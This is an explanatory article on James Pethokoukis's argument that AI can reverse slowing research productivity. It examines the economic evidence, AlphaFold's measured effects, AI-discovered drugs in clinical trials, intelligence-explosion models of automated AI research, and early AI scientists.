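# James Pethokoukis on AI, faster science and medicine

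## Who James Pethokoukis is and why he wants science to go faster

James Pethokoukis is an American economic policy writer and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. He argues that artificial intelligence can make scientific research more productive after a long decline, so slowing AI would deprive people of medicines and income. He joined AEI in 2011, after years as a journalist at Investor's Business Daily, US News & World Report and Reuters. According to the Foresight Institute's profile, *James Pethokoukis*, he contributes to the business channel CNBC and writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, where he also publishes his podcast interviews. His book *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* came out in 2023.

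### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis thinks a person's attitude to technological progress matters more than whether they are on the left or the right. He calls people who welcome progress and accept its risks Up Wing, and people who would restrain it Down Wing. He took the terms from FM-2030, the name adopted by the writer F. M. Esfandiary, who published *Up-Wingers* in 1973. FM-2030 was a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their biological limits. Pethokoukis told Brink Lindsey in a 2024 podcast interview, *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis*, that he is not a transhumanist.

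In a 2024 interview with Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, Pethokoukis suggested asking people what they think of nuclear power as a quick test of how they regard risk and whether they see technology as a solution or a problem.

He also sorts each week's news this way. In *FP! Week In Review #41* (Faster, Please!, July 2026), he put New York State's moratorium on large new data centers under Down Wing and progress in geothermal drilling under Up Wing. A third list, "Which Wing Things?", held the stories he left unassigned, including the week's news on AI safety and governance. So he does not automatically label everyone who worries about AI Down Wing, though he seldom describes Down Wingers generously.

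### The Great Downshift

Pethokoukis starts his history with the postwar boom. In the book's introduction, which Hachette Book Group posted as *An Excerpt of Conservative Futurist*, he writes that from 1948 through 1973 the US economy grew about 4 percent a year and output per hour of work rose 3 percent. He attributes two-thirds of that productivity growth to total factor productivity, the part that remains after economists account for better-trained workers and more equipment. Economists treat this remainder as a measure of innovation, although it also includes anything else they haven't accounted for.

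Then growth slowed. Pethokoukis dates the break to 1973 and calls it the Great Downshift. He says productivity growth has been weak ever since, apart from a spell around the late 1990s. The Washington Examiner's review, *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future*, gives his estimate that on the earlier path the economy would be almost twice its present size, with a median household income of $125,000 instead of $70,000. Growing about 1.4 percentage points a year faster for fifty years would make an economy twice as large as it would otherwise have been, so the estimate doesn't require extraordinary growth. The harder assumption to justify is that the postwar rate was sustainable.

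Pethokoukis stresses two causes. On The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024), he said that the United States stopped spending on research as it had in the 1960s, and that it began to regulate "as if regulation would have no impact on innovation." However, *Accelerating to Where?*, a critical review of his book in The New Atlantis, notes that total US research spending is about 3 percent of GDP, roughly its share during the space race. The government's part of that spending has fallen. On regulation, Pethokoukis points to the environmental laws of the 1970s, and above all to their effect on nuclear power. Richard Nixon wanted a thousand reactors, and Pethokoukis thinks the emerging rules made that impossible.

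Klein, a liberal columnist who agrees that the United States has made building too hard, asked why no other rich country had pulled ahead if American policy mistakes caused the slowdown. He noted that France built far more nuclear power and still has no energy too cheap to meter. Pethokoukis answered that other countries made their own mistakes, and that part of the cause was worldwide. Research had become harder and more expensive everywhere, he said, and the great inventions of the past, such as electrification and the internal combustion engine, had already delivered most of their gains.

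That is a substantial concession, which implies that federal budgets and regulation only worsened a slowdown that would have happened to some degree anyway. It also makes AI more important to his case, because better policy alone cannot make discoveries easier.

### Why research yields less than it used to

The best-known evidence that research has become harder comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split long-run growth into two terms:

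*economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers*

Research productivity here means how much technological progress a given amount of research effort produces. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen in proportion.

Computer chips are their standard example. Under Moore's Law, the number of components that fit on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of roughly 41 percent a year. The industry kept this up for decades, but by the economists' count the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If 100 researchers were enough at the start, each accounted for 0.41 percentage points of annual growth. With 1,800 researchers producing the same 41 percent, each accounts for about 0.023 points, one-eighteenth as much. NBER's summary, *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long,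 Steady Decline*, reports that chip research productivity fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so chipmakers must double their research effort each decade to keep pace.

Bloom and colleagues found declines in agriculture and medicine as well. (In drug development the pattern has its own name, Eroom's Law: new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted research dollar have fallen for decades.)

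Bloom and colleagues calculate the "number of researchers" by dividing research spending by scientists' wages rather than counting people, according to the OECD. A laboratory that spends $10 million where scientists earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Spending on computing for AI would therefore count as research effort too. A laboratory that replaced staff with equally expensive computing and discovered no more than before would show no gain in research productivity.

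The equation doesn't explain why productivity fell. The obvious explanation is that the easy discoveries have already been made. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) suggest that a good part of the decline happened because the average researcher has become less able. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people tend to go into research first, an expansion that large has to draw in less able people.

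Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. In surveys that followed the same graduates over time, people who left research for other work had earned less than those who stayed. This suggests that researchers on the margin of the profession are less able than average. Using a model based on this and other earnings patterns, they estimate that average researcher ability fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

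Ekerdt and Wu's explanation leads to a more hopeful forecast. In the growth models they use, long-run growth in ideas equals *n* / (1 − *φ*), where *n* is the growth rate of the labor force and *φ* measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. If *n* is 1 percent, ideas grow 1 percent a year when *φ* is zero and half that when *φ* is −1. Economists who blame the whole decline on ideas getting harder to find estimate too low a *φ* and therefore predict too little growth. But the dilution of talent stops once the research share of the workforce stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two effects multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85, which adds half a percentage point a year in a simple version of the model.

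Patent records provide less certain evidence for the same conclusion. In an appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared inventors by the decade of their first patent. After adjusting for year, technology and number of co-authors, they found that inventors who started in the 2010s drew roughly 40 percent fewer citations than those from the 1980s. They caution that the newer inventors may lack experience rather than ability, particularly if each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

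Even if researchers' ability has halved nationally, nobody has shown that the same happened among chip researchers. If it did, accounting for it would still leave about a ninefold decline instead of an eighteenfold one. Both explanations are probably partly true, and they have different implications for AI. Where ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to supply ever more research effort to keep growth steady. Where able researchers are scarce, an AI system as good as a strong researcher would help more directly, because running more copies of it would not lower average ability.

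### AI in the 2023 book and afterwards

AI became part of *The Conservative Futurist* late in the writing. Pethokoukis told Lindsey that he began in the summer of 2020 with a book that was "far more of a lament," and he recalled handing in the manuscript in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says that release, SpaceX's rockets and the first gene-editing cures gave the book its purpose, because they were evidence that the country could recover the future it had lost.

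AI is one of several technologies in the book. The reviewer in The New Atlantis describes a "pedal-to-the-metal" approach to AI, biotechnology, energy, robotics and space, and calls space Pethokoukis's favorite. Pethokoukis also names cures for Alzheimer's and cancer among the goals he thinks Americans should unite around. But his argument about the Great Downshift and his remedies of research money and lighter regulation do not depend on AI.

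He has since given AI a larger role. In May 2024 he told Klein that it could be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that affects many sectors of the economy at once, and that it could help people "do science better and come up with cures." He also imagined AI raising growth by a percentage point and a half for an extended period, about as much as he estimates the Great Downshift lowered it. By July 2026 he was writing that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at most intellectual tasks, could come "sooner rather than later." The following month, in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026), he rejected an essayist's claim that conservatives should oppose further advances, and in September he wrote again about the productivity of science.

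But in the same July newsletter he dismissed *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the economy grows 50 percent in 2032 and then averages 100 percent a year through 2037. He found the economics absurd no matter how capable the machines were, because of public backlash and other nontechnical constraints.

### The argument as a chain

Put together, the book, the interviews and the newsletter give an argument in five steps:

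1. Prosperity depends on new ideas.
2. Each new idea takes more research effort than it used to.
3. AI can raise the output of each researcher.
4. Faster science brings new medicines and economic growth.
5. Slowing AI therefore means forgoing some of those medicines and some of that growth.

Few economists would dispute that prosperity depends on new ideas. The claim about rising research effort has strong evidence behind it but is not settled. The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, points to work by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, who examined more than forty years of company data on research, patents and growth and questioned whether ideas are getting harder to find. The dispute matters because a large supply of AI researchers is the right remedy if low output per researcher is what holds growth back, but additional discoveries will help less if the obstacle lies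 somewhere between the discovery and the market.

We need evidence from particular cases, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, to judge whether AI raises researchers' output and whether faster science leads to medicines and growth. On the second question, Pethokoukis' doubts about *AI 2040* count against his more hopeful passages. A new drug still has to be tested, approved and manufactured. If real-world constraints rule out explosive growth, some of them will also hold back cures, so people would give up less by slowing AI.

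The final step is also partly empirical, because it depends on which AI systems a slowdown covers, how long it lasts, and whether the benefits are lost or only delayed. Patients who die before a delayed drug arrives lose its benefit, but most later patients do not. Measuring forgone benefits cannot by itself show that slowing AI would be wrong. That also requires a value judgement about how much risk is worth accepting for faster cures and who should bear it.

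Pethokoukis thinks the caution of the past half-century turned out to be "the riskiest possible thing," and this view also underlies his replies to calls for a slowdown. His main example is nuclear power, which is a fair one, but it cannot establish how dangerous advanced AI is. The reviewer in The New Atlantis objects more broadly that he treats disagreements about goals as if they were calculations about how to reach them. For instance, some religious conservatives object to parts of biotechnology on moral grounds, and a better estimate of the benefits would not answer their objections.

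## AlphaFold and AI-designed drugs

At the end of November 2020, Google DeepMind announced that the second version of AlphaFold could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Within days, Pethokoukis cited AlphaFold in *Is the great stagnation over?*, an article for The Week, and wrote that the long slowdown in technological progress "might be ready to reverse."

Pethokoukis thought AI could help research well beyond biology. Bloom and colleagues had estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily, and he thought AI could go a long way toward solving that problem as a "super-researcher." He drew on some economists' idea that AI is a general-purpose method of invention, a tool that makes many other discoveries easier. His other examples were an antibiotic that MIT researchers had found with AI and a Slovak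 company that was using it to analyze battery chemistries about ten times faster than before.

He later made a more cautious point about AlphaFold. According to Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, a third party's summaries of his newsletter, he wrote in May 2026 that AlphaFold had transformed protein prediction but that drug development was still slow.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but Hill and Stein (2026) say in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked out about 130,000 distinct protein structures, which cover less than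 0.1 percent of known proteins.

The protein-folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Trying every possible shape would take too long. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

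AlphaFold2 avoids this search by using clues from evolution. DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had already solved. Given a new sequence, it works roughly like this:

1. It searches databases for related sequences in other organisms and lines them up, so that corresponding amino acids share a column.
2. It picks out columns that tend to change together. If a mutation at position 20 usually comes with one at position 85, the two amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein, because changing only one would spoil the fit.
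3. A neural network builds a table of how every pair of positions sits relative to each other. It refines the table many times, using the aligned sequences and a check for geometrical consistency: if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C.
4. A second part of the network turns the table into coordinates by moving and rotating each amino acid in space.
5. The system runs its result back through the network several times, then gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

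AlphaFold was tested in a contest held every two years, in which teams predicted protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. Assessors treated a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to experimental accuracy. Through 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and its first 365,000 protein structure predictions in July 2021. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million for free. Ben-Tal (2026) judges in *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules* that the field made more progress in the past five years than in the previous fifty. DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team by August 2026. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system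 had largely accomplished its task.

### What the predictions changed

Researchers deposited experimental protein structures in the public Protein Data Bank at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before, even though a prediction costs almost nothing and an experiment costs $100,000. The economists Hill and Stein found this by examining 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The researchers weren't just finishing old projects, because most of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release.

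Hill and Stein suggest that some structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for. But the predictions also have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to give a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape with a particular molecule attached.

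AlphaFold did change how researchers do the experiments. In x-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire x-rays at a protein crystal and work backward from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold, researchers were about 40 percentage points more likely to use this shortcut for proteins with a relative whose structure was known than for proteins without one. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, because researchers had begun to use AlphaFold's predictions as starting structures.

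Hill and Stein then looked at the rest of protein science. Before AlphaFold, only about 8 percent of the proteins in a large curated database had an experimental structure. AlphaFold's predictions added little new information about those proteins compared with the rest, so the economists could compare how research on each group changed. As an invented example, suppose the number of papers grew by 10 percent after 2021 for proteins that already had a structure and by 32 percent for those that didn't. The estimated effect would be 1.32 / 1.10 = 1.2, a relative increase of 20 percent.

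The actual estimates were 16 to 25 percent, depending on how papers were counted, and 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The method assumes that research on the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, as it had before AlphaFold. In one of the new papers, on fertilization, AlphaFold's structure for a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, led a team to suspect that the protein joins two others to recognize an egg, and their experiments confirmed this.

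Drug research showed no such shift. Before developing a drug, scientists usually test which small molecules bind to the protein they want to affect. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in published binding tests on the newly predicted proteins through 2024. That result is less certain than the others because the estimates are noisy and drug companies keep much of this work private.

A US National Institutes of Health program estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them, so a shortage of possible targets doesn't seem to be the reason. Hill and Stein's tentative explanation is that knowing a protein's shape is not enough, because biologists must first establish what the protein does in a disease. Papers on the newly predicted proteins' role in disease have increased, so drug research may follow.

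This is encouraging but incomplete evidence for Pethokoukis' argument. AlphaFold made one step of research far cheaper. But Hill and Stein measured where research went, and their main estimates would look the same if biologists had moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones without discovering any more in total. The study therefore doesn't show that research productivity rose across the field.

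AlphaFold may also be a poor guide to what AI can do elsewhere in medicine. David Shaywitz, in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), argues that AI does best with plenty of relevant data, a clear objective and quick, reliable feedback. AlphaFold could learn from decades of solved protein structures. There is much less data on whether a drug will help a patient, and finding out can take years.

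### Reversing Eroom's Law

In *Must AI cure cancer?* (Faster, Please!, February 2026), Pethokoukis argues that a sudden cure is the wrong standard for AI. AI chief executives often invoke a cancer-free world to justify the disruption and spending that AI brings. He calls the idea "hardly a pie in the sky notion," but thinks steadily reversing Eroom's Law would be success enough.

Under Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backward), the cost of developing a new medicine roughly doubles every nine years, or grows about 8 percent a year. Pethokoukis says a new medicine now costs more than $2 billion and takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and that fewer than one in ten candidates that enter preclinical testing are approved. Much of the money is therefore spent on drugs that fail.

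Pethokoukis cites a Goldman Sachs report on roughly 100 AI-developed drug candidates as evidence that AI is changing drug development. Goldman puts their overall success rate at about 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent historically. It also estimates that AI could cut development costs by 25 to 30 percent and bring drugs to market about three years sooner.

Those would be large gains, but a single improvement of that size wouldn't reverse Eroom's Law for long. If costs grow 8 percent a year, a cut of 25 to 30 percent cancels about four years of growth. If the higher success rate lowered the cost per approved drug by a further 40 percent, the two together would cancel ten or eleven years. A lasting reversal would require AI to keep producing new savings. That is possible because the technology is still improving, but Goldman's figures don't establish that it will happen.

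Shaywitz, who wrote a 2026 paper on the subject with Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell and others, also sees a reason for caution in the industry's history. Genomics, recombinant proteins and high-throughput laboratory methods were all real advances, but none obviously improved the industry's overall productivity.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Companies test drugs on people in three main phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 is a large trial to confirm that it does.

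An earlier Boston Consulting Group analysis covered about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials. Santoro (2026) reports in the economics publication ProMarket that 80 to 90 percent succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, around 40 percent succeeded, no better than other drugs. Assuming ordinary Phase 3 results, the consultants estimated that the chance of reaching the market would rise from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent.

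Goldman's count is newer and about four times as large. Pethokoukis reports that its AI-developed candidates did better in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, but he gives no separate figure for Phase 2. Goldman's definition is also broad enough to include existing drugs that AI has matched to a new disease. Some of these may already have a safety record in people, and those should do well in Phase 1 whether or not AI found the new use.

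Santoro notes that no AI-discovered medicine has yet won approval and that the first are only now reaching Phase 3. Both overall rates, like any estimate of success from start to finish, therefore depend on an assumed success rate for the last stage.

Cost depends heavily on the phase in which drugs improve. Santoro gives average trial costs of about $4 million for Phase 1 and $13 million for Phase 2. The illustrative table below applies those costs to 100 drugs entering trials and excludes discovery costs.

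| Assumed success rates | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Trial cost per Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical: 50% then 40% | 50 | 20 | $52.5 million |
| Better in Phase 1: 85% then 40% | 85 | 34 | $44.3 million |
| Better in Phase 2: 50% then 68% | 50 | 34 | $30.9 million |

Each improvement produces 34 successful drugs instead of 20. But better Phase 1 results lower the trial cost of each success by only 16 percent, because more drugs go on to fail in the more expensive Phase 2. Better Phase 2 results lower it by 41 percent. Shaywitz and his co-authors similarly conclude from their own model that improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, helps most. Much of the work on AI focuses on earlier stages, where data are plentiful.

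Santoro explains the difference by distinguishing two ways a drug can fail. The molecule may be badly designed, or it may target the wrong protein. AI has become good at designing molecules, which is mostly a matter of chemistry and physics. Choosing the right protein requires an understanding of the disease that biologists often lack.

### A drug for pulmonary fibrosis

In the most promising result so far, Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK. The company says going from a target to a candidate ready for safety testing took about eighteen months and $2.6 million. This stage traditionally takes four to six years.

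The Phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out. That amount rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in the 17 on placebo.

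That is encouraging for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But the groups were tiny, the margins of error overlapped, and 12 weeks is too short to tell whether patients live longer. Insilico announced rentosertib in 2021, but the drug still needs larger trials and has not been approved. In 2025, Recursion, another prominent AI drug company, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug after early signs of a benefit did not hold up.

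### Human trials as the bottleneck

Rentosertib's history suggests that faster discovery can save only a small part of the total time it takes to develop a drug. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test in people. (OpenAI, which has an interest in promoting AI for medicine, puts the average for clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years.) If AI cuts discovery to one year and testing stays the same, the total falls from eleven years to eight. Discovery would be four times as fast, but patients would get the drug only 27 percent sooner, and they would still wait seven years if discovery were instant.

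Faster discovery can also produce more drug candidates, but testing them in trials takes patients, hospitals and money. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report that venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug companies this decade and that very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor they consulted, expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory paperwork but not with the hard work of running a trial at hundreds of sites.

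Primack and Rychlewski do mention that Moderna and Merck are using AI in a late-stage (Phase 3) cancer trial to choose the tumor targets for each patient's treatment. This contributes to medicine, but in a different way from discovering a drug that many patients can take.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that better drugs could shorten trials, perhaps to one year. His suggestion has some merit, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But doctors still have to wait to see whether a slow disease returns or a side effect appears after several years. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo disagrees with Amodei and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

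Pethokoukis' post partly answers this by citing Goldman's estimate that only about a year and a half of the time saved would come from the earliest discovery phase, and some of the rest from faster patient recruitment and data analysis during trials. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, describes Formation Bio, a startup already using AI to speed up trials.

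The post doesn't propose any change to drug regulation, even though Pethokoukis blames regulation for much of the slowdown in other industries. The economist Samuel Hammond, one of his interview guests, has argued that a flood of AI-generated applications could overwhelm the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients, but that the FDA should determine much faster which decisions a model is reliable enough to support.

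Regulatory reform could matter as much as better AI here. In the example above, cutting three years from human testing would bring the drug to patients as early as cutting three years from discovery. Some of the testing time goes to paperwork and slow recruitment, which reform could reduce without better AI. The rest goes to finding out whether a drug works and is safe, and shortening that could mean approving drugs on weaker evidence.

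## AI systems that do research themselves

AlphaFold and the programs that design drugs are tools that scientists direct. Pethokoukis is also interested in AI systems that could do research themselves, including research on AI. In November 2025 he discussed the idea with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, in the podcast episode *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*. Pethokoukis said AI optimists get excited about what would happen to science "if AI becomes a super research assistant," rather than about automating customer service.

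### The software intelligence explosion

Pethokoukis opened by asking how Davidson's new paper built on his earlier work about economic growth. According to Play Podcasts' transcript of *Faster, Please! — The Podcast*, Davidson replied that for most of history more food led to more people and therefore more workers. That stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. If people could manufacture minds as capable as their own, he argued, they could again turn extra output into extra workers.

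Pethokoukis remarked that nearly all the public discussion was about building data centers, while Davidson was writing about software. Davidson agreed, and called software "in a way, the scariest way" to create more minds because it is the fastest. His argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers make AI algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies of an AI system.
2. Once AI is better than any human at research, each copy is an additional researcher.
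3. The copies find further improvements, which allow the same chips to run still more copies.
4. The cycle repeats without anyone having to build a chip or a factory.

This is a software intelligence explosion. Davidson cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that running the same AI system becomes 10 to 1,000 times cheaper in a year. Even at the low end, a company with the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers could run 10,000 a year later on the same budget. He compared that with the few hundred people who he said were advancing the best algorithms. (Pethokoukis joked that they all seemed to earn a billion dollars each.)

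More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. The pace depends on which grows faster, the AI workforce or the difficulty of the work. Economists call the returns to research effort *r*. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times the work from twice the workforce, so it takes twice as long.

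The table below assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes six months, a figure chosen for illustration.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 4.3 months | 3.1 months | 2.2 months |

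The last two rows use the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which are based on past progress in three areas of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Davidson co-wrote that paper, but he and Tom Houlden were more guarded in the 2025 paper he discussed with Pethokoukis. They gave about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

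Computing power may well be another obstacle. AI researchers need it to test their ideas, and if their number grows a hundredfold on the same chips, each has a hundredth as much for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra thinking can replace extra computing. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. An explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss one reason they might: some major advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, only show their benefits at large scale, so small experiments could miss them.

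Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They judge that the productivity gains from this automation haven't yet reached the level that would set off an explosion but are probably approaching it.

Even a full software explosion might not help patients much at first. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI may not greatly speed up technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Davidson's argument is therefore mostly about how quickly AI could improve, and Pethokoukis needs a further argument to show that this improvement would lead to cures.

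### Pethokoukis on the pace of change

Pethokoukis' own predictions are more cautious than his choice of guests might suggest. In October 2025 he told James Miller, an economist who fears that AI will destroy humanity, that he was "very cautious about making any kind of predictions" about the technology. A month earlier he had told Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about a discussion he moderated between an AEI economist and the head of a leading AI company. When he asked them how AI might affect people's lives, the economist imagined AI transcribing doctors' appointments, while the chief executive expected AI-driven medicine to make all human death optional within a decade. Pethokoukis said he sounds "unbelievably gloomy" to people in the San Francisco Bay Area when he describes the usual economist's view.

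He had already addressed timing in a March 2025 essay for AEI's magazine, The American Enterprise. AEI's *Is Transformative Artificial Intelligence Just Around the Corner?* (2025) introduced the essay as an assessment of the potential and timing of transformative AI, meaning AI that revolutionizes the economy and society.

By May 2026 he was describing the feedback loop in his own words. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026), he writes that AI agents able to run experiments and debug models are emerging, and that steady compounding could be enough without any single breakthrough. He asks whether Washington policymakers now have to reckon with the Singularity, which he defines as economic growth so rapid that standard economic intuitions begin to fail. In the subtitle, he describes both the evidence for AI improving itself and the bottlenecks as real.

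In July, Pethokoukis opened his Faster, Please! piece *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'* by quoting Mallaby's claim that generative AI heralds the most profound change since humans became capable of abstract thought. Pethokoukis called the claim a pure expression of the "San Francisco Consensus." He said that perhaps his favorite exchange came when he asked why so many economists doubt that AI will be utterly transformative. Mallaby answered that the technology was advancing extremely fast.

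His AEI posts that autumn were mostly about the obstacles. On September 9 he published *A World Where AI Is a "Normal" Technology*, using a phrase that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had popularized the year before. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. A week later, in *AI's Early Impact on Science Productivity* (2026), Pethokoukis returned to the idea that a less productive innovation system may explain at least part of the long slowdown in US productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026) allows that AI "might well have a major economic impact" beyond the current investment boom, but warns that "patience continues to be required."

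In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (October 2026), Pethokoukis reports on a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In every group, roughly four in five people expected late 2030 to be much the same as 2026. If AI does change everything, he writes, "lots of us will be surprised."

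AI may well advance faster than forecasters expect. In 2022 the same institute's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. That forecast was about what AI could do, but how much the world changes by 2030 also depends on how quickly companies, hospitals and governments use it, and cautious forecasts about adoption have more historical support.

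Pethokoukis is therefore hopeful about how capable AI will become and patient about its effects on the economy. These views are consistent as long as he doesn't treat each advance in AI as a sign that new medicines will soon follow.

### What AI scientists have done in the laboratory

An AI scientist carries out several steps of research itself, such as forming a hypothesis, planning an experiment and analyzing the results. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built one called Robin from several language-model agents with different jobs. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, set it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The work went roughly like this:

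1. Robin searched the scientific literature for processes that might drive the disease, compared them in pairs and ranked them. It settled on the way cells at the back of the eye clear away debris from the light-sensing cells.
2. It read about existing drugs that might improve this clearing and ranked those too.
3. Human scientists tested several of the drugs on retinal cells in a dish.
4. Robin analyzed the measurements. One compound, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, had increased the clearing.
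5. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity to find out why, and proposed more drugs to test. Among these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It also increased the clearing.

The project took about two and a half months. Robin supplied the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis, but people did all the bench work. Ripasudil had a promising effect in cells, but a clinical trial is needed to find out whether it saves patients' sight. Since ripasudil is an existing drug, its safety record could shorten that work.

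Google's Co-Scientist, announced in February 2025, focuses on hypotheses. Some of its agents propose explanations and others criticize them. The system then compares the proposals in pairs in a tournament, revises the strongest ones, and repeats the process. Google's researchers and their partners tested some of the leukemia drugs it suggested on cancer cells in a dish, and several slowed the cells' growth.

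In the best-known test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain packages of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. They had spent about a decade working out the answer but had not yet published it. They gave Co-Scientist some background with the question, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs: the packages pick up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria.

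That was impressive, but comparing two days with ten years is misleading. Penadés' group spent much of the decade doing experiments that established the answer was true, and Co-Scientist did none of them. The group had also published part of the solution in an earlier paper. The test does suggest that AI could have pointed the group to the right experiment much sooner, which would have saved a lot of time if they had believed it.

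### Why mathematics moved faster

AI has gone much further in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture about points in a plane. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) found that mathematicians and AI had settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than in the previous three decades.

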